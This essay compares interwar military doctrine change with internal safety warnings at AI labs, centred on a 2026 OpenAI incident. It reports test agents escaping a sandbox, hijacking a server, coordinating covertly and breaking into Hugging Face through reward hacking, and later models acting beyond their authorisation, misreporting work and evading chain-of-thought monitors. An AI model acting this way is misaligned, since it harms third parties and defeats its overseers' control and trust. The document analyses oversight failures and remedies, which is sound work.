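# Why safety warnings from inside AI labs often fail to change what the labs do

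## What is an internal safety warning, and what counts as a change in practice?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An internal safety warning is a statement from a lab's own staff, or an alert from the software that monitors its computers, that a model, a test or a plan is unsafe. Staff and monitoring software often detect a danger before anyone outside the lab does, because they deal with models before release and with some that are never released. Labs often carry on much as before after receiving such warnings. Historians and political scientists have spent four decades on a similar question, which is why armed forces whose own officers doubted their way of fighting sometimes overhauled it and sometimes did not.

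According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, a monitoring tool flagged AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) probing the company's research network on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test behind the activity need not stop. Two weeks later, agents in tests of the same kind broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In May 1939, Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, who commanded the bombers of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), told the Air Ministry that it was "utterly fantastic" to expect his half-trained gunners to defend their aircraft, in a report reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt*. Once war came, the RAF lost so many bombers in daylight raids that it quickly abandoned such raids, according to War History Online.

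Ludlow-Hewitt's warning was a considered report from a commander-in-chief, while the one at OpenAI was an automated alert sent to whoever was on shift. But both warnings were accurate, both reached somebody whose job was to deal with them, and both times the plan went ahead. Neither case proves negligence. The Air Ministry had about four months before war broke out, which was hardly long enough to retrain a force of gunners, and the OpenAI staff had seen agents misusing an internal server, which is less serious than attacking another company.

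### From training run to release

A training run is the long computation that produces a model or improves an existing one. Reinforcement learning is a common later stage in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the lab adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's ExploitGym, the test behind the June alert, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It runs in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no access to the open internet. The test is itself hazardous because the company leaves off the filters that would stop a public model from attempting an attack, so that it can measure the model's full ability before designing safeguards.

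Outsiders mostly watch whether a lab releases a model and with what protections. But labs do a good deal with a model before that decision, and some models are never released. In a separate account, OpenAI explains that in May and June 2026 it began reinforcement learning runs for several research models it did not intend to release, and that one of them drove the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in. A safety process that begins when a release date approaches would have reviewed that model late or not at all.

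Decision rights are the recognised authority to stop, delay or approve a run, a test or a release. The people who hold them need not be those closest to the evidence. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company assesses how capable its frontier models are and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The group also oversees the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them, which OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework. A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Titles and committees vary from lab to lab, but the pattern of staff advising more senior people who make the decision is easy to recognise, and the on-call staff of 27 June were also giving advice.

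Below the committees, the relevant knowledge is spread across several teams. OpenAI concluded after the break-in that the agents' behaviour had not fitted neatly into its existing categories of safety incident and security incident, and that recognising it could take people from security, safety, post-training (the later stages of shaping a model) and alignment (the work of getting models to act as their makers intend). OpenAI listed "clarify decision rights" for such incidents among its remedies, which suggests that it had been unclear who had the authority to decide.

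### One-off and standing changes

A warning can lead to a one-off change, which affects a single decision, as when a lab cancels a release. It can also lead to a standing change to rules, authority or resources, which affects future decisions too. The difference matters because people who secure only a one-off change have to make their case again the next time, perhaps to different managers and on a tighter schedule.

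OpenAI made both a one-off change and a standing rule that summer. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the internal server they were misusing, the company took the server offline and closed the holes they had used. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. This pause was the one-off change, since it dealt with one server and did not settle who should halt a test the next time agents behaved strangely. The rule came after the break-in. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if an alert has summoned them and they cannot establish within thirty minutes that it is a false alarm. Under such a rule, the burden of proof on 27 June would have been on anyone who wanted the test to continue.

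Announcing a rule is not yet a standing change, though. In *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, a study of the US Army and Marine Corps, Gallo (2018) quotes the political scientist Stephen Rosen's view that a new manual does not count as innovation if it leaves the organisation's "essential workings" as they were. Gallo is far more interested in manuals than Rosen is, but he agrees on this. He adds that armed forces may have a motive to exaggerate how much a new manual changes, because doing so makes them look relevant or obedient. Labs have similar motives when they revise a safety framework. OpenAI's August plan mixes measures already in force with others that it was still developing, and evidence that either kind has changed practice has to come from what the company does at the next alert.

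### Five steps from warning to rule

For a warning to end in a standing change, five things have to happen.

1. A person or a monitoring system notices the danger.
2. Whoever noticed it reports it beyond their own team.
3. The report reaches someone with decision rights over the activity.
4. That person acts on it, by stopping, delaying or altering the activity.
5. The organisation turns the response into a standing rule.

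A warning can fail at any of these points. The failures look alike from outside, because little changes in each case, but they need different remedies. For example, better monitoring will not help if the alerts already reach people who can only advise.

Noticing problems is hard, but organisations can choose to look for them. The military historian Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, argues that armed forces rarely study even their last war, and that when they do, they tend to pick out what suits their preconceptions. He finds only two major efforts to learn from the First World War, one American and one German. In the German effort, General Hans von Seeckt set up fifty-seven committees and asked them, among other things, which problems raised by the war were still unsolved.

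The middle steps depend on how the organisation is structured. Gallo draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued in 1971 that large organisations with many subdivisions produce many proposals for change but adopt few, because their tasks are so varied that the people at the top struggle to get everyone else to change. Something like this happened at OpenAI. In late May, one internal team observed agents leaving messages for each other, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what those messages meant.

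For the last step, *Fit For Purpose*, Nash's history of training in Ludlow-Hewitt's Bomber Command, gives a good example of a rule that existed mainly on paper. Bomber crews were bad at finding their way, so in May 1939 the RAF decided to make the observer, a specialist member of the crew, fully responsible for navigation. Eighteen months later, a staff officer visiting a training group found that observers were the "weakest link of the crew" and especially poor at map reading. The pilots' course at the same stage of training included no practical navigation.

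Not every warning should succeed. Some are false alarms, and a lab that stopped every test at every alert would learn very little about its models. Others are right about the danger but wrong about the remedy. Ludlow-Hewitt complained in his report for 1938 of "phenomenally slow progress" in navigation training and blamed the ignorance of senior officers. The problem was real, since on the first night of the war Bomber Command sent out six aircraft and none found the target. But in May 1939 he had objected to treating the observer as the navigator, because he believed the captain of the aircraft must be able to do the job. Such complications are easy to miss in hindsight. Murray warns that historians who work backwards from a famous victory or defeat leave out the uncertainty people faced when they decided, and the same caution applies to anyone reading a lab's incident report.

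### Why scholars study the years 1919 to 1939

Doctrine is an armed force's settled view of how it will fight. Scholars disagree about where to look for it. Barry Posen's 1984 book *The Sources of Military Doctrine* is the field's usual starting point, according to *Methodologies and Models in Military Innovation Studies*. Posen looked at how the French, British and German forces were structured between the wars and how they deployed their units. Gallo restricts the term to documents that the force has formally approved, and he criticises Posen for citing none of the manuals those forces used.

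The RAF shows what Gallo's tidier definition can miss. By 1934 Britain had recognised Germany as the likely enemy, and a strategy of bombing Germany called for long-range bombers. Yet 22 of the RAF's 39 bomber squadrons were to fly the Hawker Hart, a light bomber. Nash says this was because of money. A squadron of twelve Harts cost £245,000 to buy, against £375,000 for the longer-range Virginia. Anyone who read only the bombing theory would have misjudged what the RAF could do, so it is safer to infer doctrine from manuals, training and equipment together. The same applies to a lab's practice, meaning the rules and habits by which it trains, tests and releases models. The lab's published safety framework is only one piece of evidence about that practice.

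The period between the two world wars attracts researchers because it is close to an experiment. Murray points out that nearly every major capability of the Second World War had appeared in some early form by November 1918, including strategic bombing, submarine warfare, aircraft carriers and the combined use of infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft. Several countries could therefore draw on much the same technology and recent experience. Over the next twenty years they made different choices, mostly in peacetime, and had no way to test them until the next war.

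Tanks are the standard example. The German officer Heinz Guderian sought out the latest writings from Britain, where the theorists J.F.C. Fuller and B.H. Liddell Hart were promoting mechanised warfare, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*. The British had the ideas first, yet in May 1940 German tanks and motorised infantry, supported by aircraft, outmanoeuvred the French and British armies. Those armies had deployed for a static war like the last one, according to 1914-1918-online's *Military Lessons of the First World War*. Murray gives more credit to the German studies of the 1920s than to borrowed ideas, but on either account the difference between the armies was how they used knowledge that was open to all of them. He draws a similar lesson from the American record, that education, experimentation and leadership mattered most,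 while technology and resources were only "enablers".

Findings from 1919 to 1939 may overstate how readily an organisation changes in quieter times. Gallo suspects that the period was unusual, since it was among the most innovative in military history and lay between its two most catastrophic wars. He cites Harvey Sapolsky and colleagues, who argue that the second war was essentially a continuation of the first, so armed forces spent the interval finishing experiments they had already begun.

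### Four schools, and how they carry over to labs

In a 2006 survey, Adam Grissom sorted research on military innovation into four schools, which Griffin (2017) summarises in *Military Innovation Studies*. The civil-military school, represented by Posen, holds that armed forces avoid change because it brings uncertainty, so political leaders who see a growing threat must force it on them. To succeed, those leaders need mavericks, insiders with military expertise who will openly challenge the accepted view. The interservice school, represented by Sapolsky, who studied the US Navy's Polaris missile programme, focuses on rivalry between services such as an army and a navy. Services compete for money and new missions, and that competition affects which weapons and ideas they adopt.

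Rosen studies how branches of a single service, such as cavalry and tanks, compete over what the next war will demand. In his account, senior officers who favour a new way of fighting prevail by creating a promotion pathway that lets younger officers who practise it reach high rank. Elizabeth Kier, who represents the cultural school, compared French and British doctrine between the world wars. She gave most weight to organisational culture, the shared assumptions that make some options seem natural to members and others unthinkable. On that view, two armies can face the same threat and draw opposite conclusions from it.

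Grissom also noticed that all four schools mainly described change that started at the top, and that researchers had paid little attention to change that began lower down. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, instead calls Rosen's theory "bottom-up", presumably because it attributes change to competition within a service. But in Rosen's account, as Gallo presents it, senior leaders work out the new idea of how to win and mid-level officers then put it into effect, which is closer to Grissom's reading. The lack of research on change from below is a problem for the study of warnings, because most people who raise them are not at the top.

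Later research has begun to fill this gap, but the results are not especially encouraging. Griffin describes Nina Kollars's work on gun trucks, vehicles that soldiers armed and armoured themselves, which found that troops could solve their immediate problem without producing any permanent innovation. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, suggested that good improvisation in the field may even reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. The equivalent in a lab would be an engineer who quietly patches each hole as it appears, so that nobody has to debate whether the tests should be running.

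When the comparison is applied to AI, a lab's practice corresponds to military doctrine, its staff to officers, and boards and governments to civilian leaders. Each school suggests a different point at which a warning might stall. Culture affects what staff notice and think worth reporting, and promotion determines who will hold decision rights in a few years. Rivalry and outside authority have more influence on whether the people who hold those rights now will use them. The comparison is imperfect, most obviously because a board is part of the company it oversees, while an army answers to a government outside it.

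## What happened to the warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. Staff or monitoring tools at OpenAI had noticed trouble at least four times before then. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report with a dated table of events, and a companion post, on 26 August.

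Nearly everything public about the early warnings comes from OpenAI or people who work there. OpenAI writes that its report concentrates on technical lessons, and that it was still reviewing how its staff respond when models misbehave in training and tests. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The early warnings all came before that period.

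The table follows each warning through the five steps, from noticing a danger to making a standing rule.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they could decide | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the break-in | Two employees, then senior executives | Executives could add monitoring or slow the tests | Step 4: executives kept to the schedule |
| Late May | One internal team | OpenAI does not say | Step 2 or 3: the leaders who needed it in July did not have it |
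| 27 June | On-call responders | They could advise on stopping the test | Step 3 or 4: they advised that it need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | Leaders of the incident response | They could take systems offline; OpenAI does not say who approved the restart | Step 4: staff repaired the server and the tests resumed |
| 8 to 13 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nothing, without an alert | Step 1: no alert reached the researchers running the test |
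| 19 July | Security responders | They could stop the tests, and did | It led to action, six days after the break-in ended |

### The emails and the May observation

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives because they thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. This is the earliest known warning, and it reached people with the authority to act on it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story based on those messages, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

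*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, adds detail about who those people might have been. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. Their account does not establish who answered the emails. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but he did not address the particular complaint.

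The complaint was right on at least one point. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, and looks for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many large training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. But OpenAI admits in its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the software did not run on the tests that led to the break-in.

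In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents sending each other messages on what the company calls an improvised message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when their task rules forbade it. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it did next. The team may have told its managers and got no answer, or it may have treated the episode as an oddity of one training run. We know only that the observation either had not reached the leaders handling the July incident or had reached them in a form that meant little to them.

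Staff formally had a way to report an observation like this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company detects safety incidents, sorts them by urgency and responds. The response plan behind it accepts reports from employees as well as from automated monitoring and users, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI published the framework on 28 May, in almost the same week that one of its teams saw something that belonged in this process.

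The May activity was also more serious than a breach of test rules. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents were already hijacking Hugging Face user accounts and probing the site for weaknesses that month. OpenAI says that this activity came from unrelated research and that it has no evidence of a link to the July incident. Even so, a proper inquiry in May might have found that another company was already affected.

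### The alert of 27 June

The responders who picked up the June alert traced the activity to ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of hacking ability, and worked out that agents were using the internal server as a message board and a way to move around the network. Those were two of the facts that mattered most in July. But the responders seem to have missed that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before. Staff found that out only on 5 July, after the server had failed.

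OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping the test was not required, while Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that they "determined" it need not stop. The two words differ on who made the decision. If the staff only gave advice, somebody else decided to continue, and OpenAI has not identified that person. If the staff made the decision, whoever was on shift could let a hazardous test continue after it had reached the company's own network. In either case, OpenAI does not describe anyone more senior considering the question.

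Stopping the test would probably have shortened the agents' control of the server, which lasted another week. It might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have restarted the test after a repair, as it did in July. The larger loss was that the responders' knowledge of the message board did not carry over to the next incident.

### The repair of 5 to 7 July

The server's failure made the problem hard to ignore. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account on it and other signs of an intruder with full control. They removed the login details the agents had been sharing, blocked the known weak points and told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. Rebuilding the server removed its message board as a side effect.

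On-call staff had described that board eight days earlier in their write-up of the June alert, but OpenAI says the leaders of the July response were unaware of it. They appear to have treated the case as a server break-in, so they fixed the server. They did not know that agents on separate tasks had been cooperating and sharing methods.

That knowledge would have shown that replacing the server was not enough. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the old board and the unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for this sort of behaviour. A new server could not remove behaviour the model had already learned, and anyone who had connected the May observation, the June alert and the July outage would have had a strong reason to keep the tests switched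 off until the model had been examined.

The people who restarted the tests had some reason for confidence. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, although OpenAI does not say whether anybody was watching them. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators began to suspect its agents only after a new alert on 19 July. On 20 July they linked the agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face.

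Even after the alert that worked, which came at 12:03, responders didn't begin shutting down the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems. Those secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### Why did nobody stop the tests?

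Staff may have mistaken the signals for the normal messiness of a hacking test, or perhaps nobody clearly owned the problem, or stopping seemed too disruptive. These explanations could all be true and could reinforce one another, since people under pressure to keep a schedule have a reason to prefer the harmless reading of an alert. They still call for different remedies. Better criteria would help if the company misread the signals, but it would need something else if it read them correctly and carried on anyway.

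The evidence best supports the view that staff mistook what they saw for routine activity. OpenAI says nearly as much about 5 July, saying that the wider implications "were not yet understood" at that point. For 27 June this is an inference, but a reasonable one. The responders had traced an alert about hacking to a hacking test, which would naturally seem to explain it, but knowing the source did not establish that the activity was within the test's limits.

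Cheating was also a familiar problem. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, has been around for at least a decade. OpenAI describes combating it as a constant effort and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Most are simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. People who deal with minor cheating all the time could easily treat a serious case as another minor one.

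Something similar may have happened with the benchmark tasks. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Anyone looking at those figures would probably have seen a measurement flaw rather than a danger. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that could not solve a task kept trying, with increasingly improper methods, so the unsolved tasks had become a safety problem.

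OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons for their advice, which leaves a large gap in this explanation. They may have recognised that the behaviour was serious but trusted the sandbox to contain it. If so, they misjudged the defences rather than mistaking the alert for routine, and sharper definitions of a serious incident would do less to correct that error.

The evidence that nobody was clearly responsible for the problem is more indirect. Information was not passed on between May, June and July, and OpenAI has promised to clarify decision rights and specify which teams must join a response. But companies promise remedies for many reasons after an embarrassment, so these promises do not prove that confusion over authority caused any particular decision. To establish that, we would need to know whom the May team told and who approved the restart on 7 July.

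OpenAI's two accounts also differ in how far the company blames itself. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the companion post, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs contributed to the incident. The post more plainly admits that the failure lay in how people handled the signals as well as in the technology. The report's more cautious wording may reflect legal exposure. Several state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to preserve documents, Alabama had issued a subpoena that same week, and California sued in November.

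OpenAI's technical report contains almost nothing about what OpenAI would have lost by stopping. OpenAI does not say whether anyone considered the schedule on 27 June or 7 July. The best evidence is the executives' reply to the two employees, which explicitly put the release timetable first. But that reply concerned a general complaint about monitoring, made months earlier, and cannot show what a responder was thinking on a particular night in June. Also, the research model that did most of the damage had no release date to meet, although the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product.

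Later events confirm that stopping was expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new controls had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. But it has also shown that it will sometimes accept such expense and delays without a disaster to force it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. In that case people were using the model in their ordinary work and could see that something was wrong, whereas a model that attacks things during a hacking test appears to be doing its job.

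Some outside researchers told The New York Times that they had found serious security flaws at OpenAI in recent months and that the company disregarded them at first. Pusateri says that OpenAI acts on such reports immediately. If the researchers are right, OpenAI was slow to act even on conventional security reports, and the novelty of AI agents explains less of what happened in June and July than OpenAI's account suggests.

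### What OpenAI had changed by December

OpenAI stopped a great deal of work once it understood what its agents had done. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every job that used the family of research models behind the break-in, though on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. These changes were large but one-off, since each would end when managers judged that work could resume.

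OpenAI made a more lasting change to its monitoring. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. In August, it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a more powerful model it was then preparing. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Committing that much computing power is a substantial step, but it also gives the company an ongoing reason to cut back on monitoring.

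OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably true, but it isn't very reassuring, because staff had earlier warnings than that. A team had seen the behaviour six weeks before the breach, and the older tool had alerted staff two weeks before it, but in June nothing obliged anyone to stop.

OpenAI had the thirty-minute rule in operation by 18 August. If responders had followed such a rule on 19 July, they would have paused the tests at about 12:35, some two hours before agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI also let staff who receive the most severe alerts end an experiment themselves. This may be the most valuable change for anyone who raises a warning, because it gives the decision to people who, by OpenAI's account, were only giving advice in June.

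The rule still has weaknesses. It applies to the most severe alerts from the new monitoring system, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a separate cybersecurity tool. Its effect also depends on what staff count as a false alarm. The June responders knew that the activity was real and which test had caused it. On a strict reading of the rule, they would have had to pause, but on a looser one they could have called the alert a false alarm because it came from a hacking test rather than an intruder, and let the test continue.

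The severity triggers would list behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. Under these triggers, the message board alone would have been enough to require staff to escalate the June alert. But OpenAI was still developing them in August. Its plan for clearer decision rights covered pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart, but did not say who would hold those rights.

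On 16 September OpenAI began rolling out a new process for staff to report safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The same day it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which models behave in ways their makers did not intend, together with six reports from the previous six months. The new staff process deals with the second of the five steps, where the May observation may have stopped. It would not have helped the two employees who emailed executives, because they had no difficulty reaching the right people.

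OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed a more ambitious change. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Anyone who wanted to restart a run would then have to argue that it was safe enough, which apparently nobody formally had to do on 7 July. But the company called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework. Three employees it dismissed soon afterwards feared that it might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

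By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containment during research, close monitoring of models in internal use, and incident response as parts of one system that runs from training to release. This suggests that the company no longer treats safety mainly as a check before release. It is weaker evidence about the August plan's severity triggers and decision rights, because a public description cannot show whether a junior responder would feel free to use the system against a research team with a deadline.

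The closest thing to a test of the new arrangements came on 20 September, when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. This was a considerably firmer response than in July, when it resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. But the kill switch meant to shut the model down failed. OpenAI had said in August that it was building tools to let responders halt tests quickly and conclusively, but a month later its staff still could not count on stopping a model when they decided to.

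## Why do some warnings stop a release when others do not?

On 28 September 2026, about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own staff had found in testing. The cancellation is one of the clearest public cases of an internal warning stopping a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt the model was behaving slightly oddly. It withdrew the update within days.

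### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Astra is OpenAI's name for its flagship models. According to a Reuters story in Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), the company planned to build GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and designed it to handle more complex tasks without human help. The internal tests raised doubts about whether the model would keep to its task and report honestly what it did, and anyone who leaves a model to work alone has to trust it to do both.

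*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal report that broke the news, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra acted beyond its assigned tasks during testing and used outside tools and services without asking permission. It did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

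Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the failure more mildly, telling Reuters that the model was better in some ways, such as "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Her wording suggests that the model narrowly missed an existing standard. She gave no scores in the remarks Reuters quoted, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came, or whether one that was just as deceptive but more obedient would have passed.

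It is also unclear who made the decision. If OpenAI followed its usual process, Jain's staff probably supplied the evidence and someone more senior cancelled the launch. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". He gives OpenAI credit for it but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

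OpenAI confirmed the cancellation one day before its annual developer conference, according to CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar thought the company might otherwise have announced the model there.

Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. Staff may therefore keep using a model, or building on it, after its launch is cancelled. This limits what the decision achieved, since a release standard does not cover research models like the one behind most of July's damage.

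### What OpenAI released afterwards

OpenAI cancelled only the larger GPT-6.1 model, Astra. GPT-6.1 also came in a smaller, cheaper version, Sol. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares GPT-6.1 Sol's prices with those of its successor. A Chinese review, 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), dates the previous version of Sol to the September developer conference. If both are right, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol within a day or so of confirming that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

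On 7 October, OpenAI published a system card, the safety report that a lab issues alongside a model, for updated versions of two other small models. The contents page of that card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a test of "blocker deception", which presumably measures whether a model hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists a test for "coding deception" in the same place and has no test called "blocker deception" in its contents. OpenAI may have renamed an old test. If it added a new one, that would be a small but sensible lasting change, since misreported work was one of the two faults that had just stopped one of its launches.

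The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, fifty days after the cancellation. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the system card, OpenAI reported that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the software that monitors its chain of thought. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

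So one of the faults behind the September cancellation was present, at least to some degree, in a model that OpenAI released in November. The two decisions can be consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra might be far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra but slightly less honest than GPT-6 Astra, and the unauthorised actions may have mattered more in September than the misleading reports. It is also possible that OpenAI lowered its bar, or that a second cancellation seemed too expensive. Determining which explanation is right would require comparing GPT-6.1 Astra directly with GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, but the published comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra.

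Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". He argues that as models improve, tests become more misleading and the demands on the models grow, so a lab whose scores stay about the same is losing ground. His argument is strongest for the results on test recognition. If a model behaves well partly because it detects that it is being tested, a good score gives less reason to release it.

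### GPT-4o and the test in India

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's own account of May 2025, some expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no evaluation designed to measure sycophancy. It gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and released the update.

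That choice was understandable, since testers often feel that a new model is a bit strange. The mistake was to treat the user trial as evidence against the testers' concerns. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to get good ratings.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. It also promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including deception, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user figures looked good.

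A release can go ahead before anyone has the chance to object. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint safety board to review major releases. In 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing search users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out. The board had formal authority over releases, but that authority had little effect if a partner could start a test without asking.

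### Delays that ended in a release

Many warnings have only a partial effect, such as delaying a release. In July 2025, OpenAI was about to publish an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers. Roughly a week before the launch, Sam Altman postponed it for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Altman did not point to a failed test. Aidan Clark, the project's head of research, praised the model but said, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw it later as it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update. The company released the model in August.

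OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that these abilities were critical, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model with "critical" abilities can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI expanded its safety tests of the model and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements.

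The evidence became stronger over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so it built a new test from twenty that became known more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

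On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In a set of tests that used tricks to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind that incident, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. At launch, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced security work.

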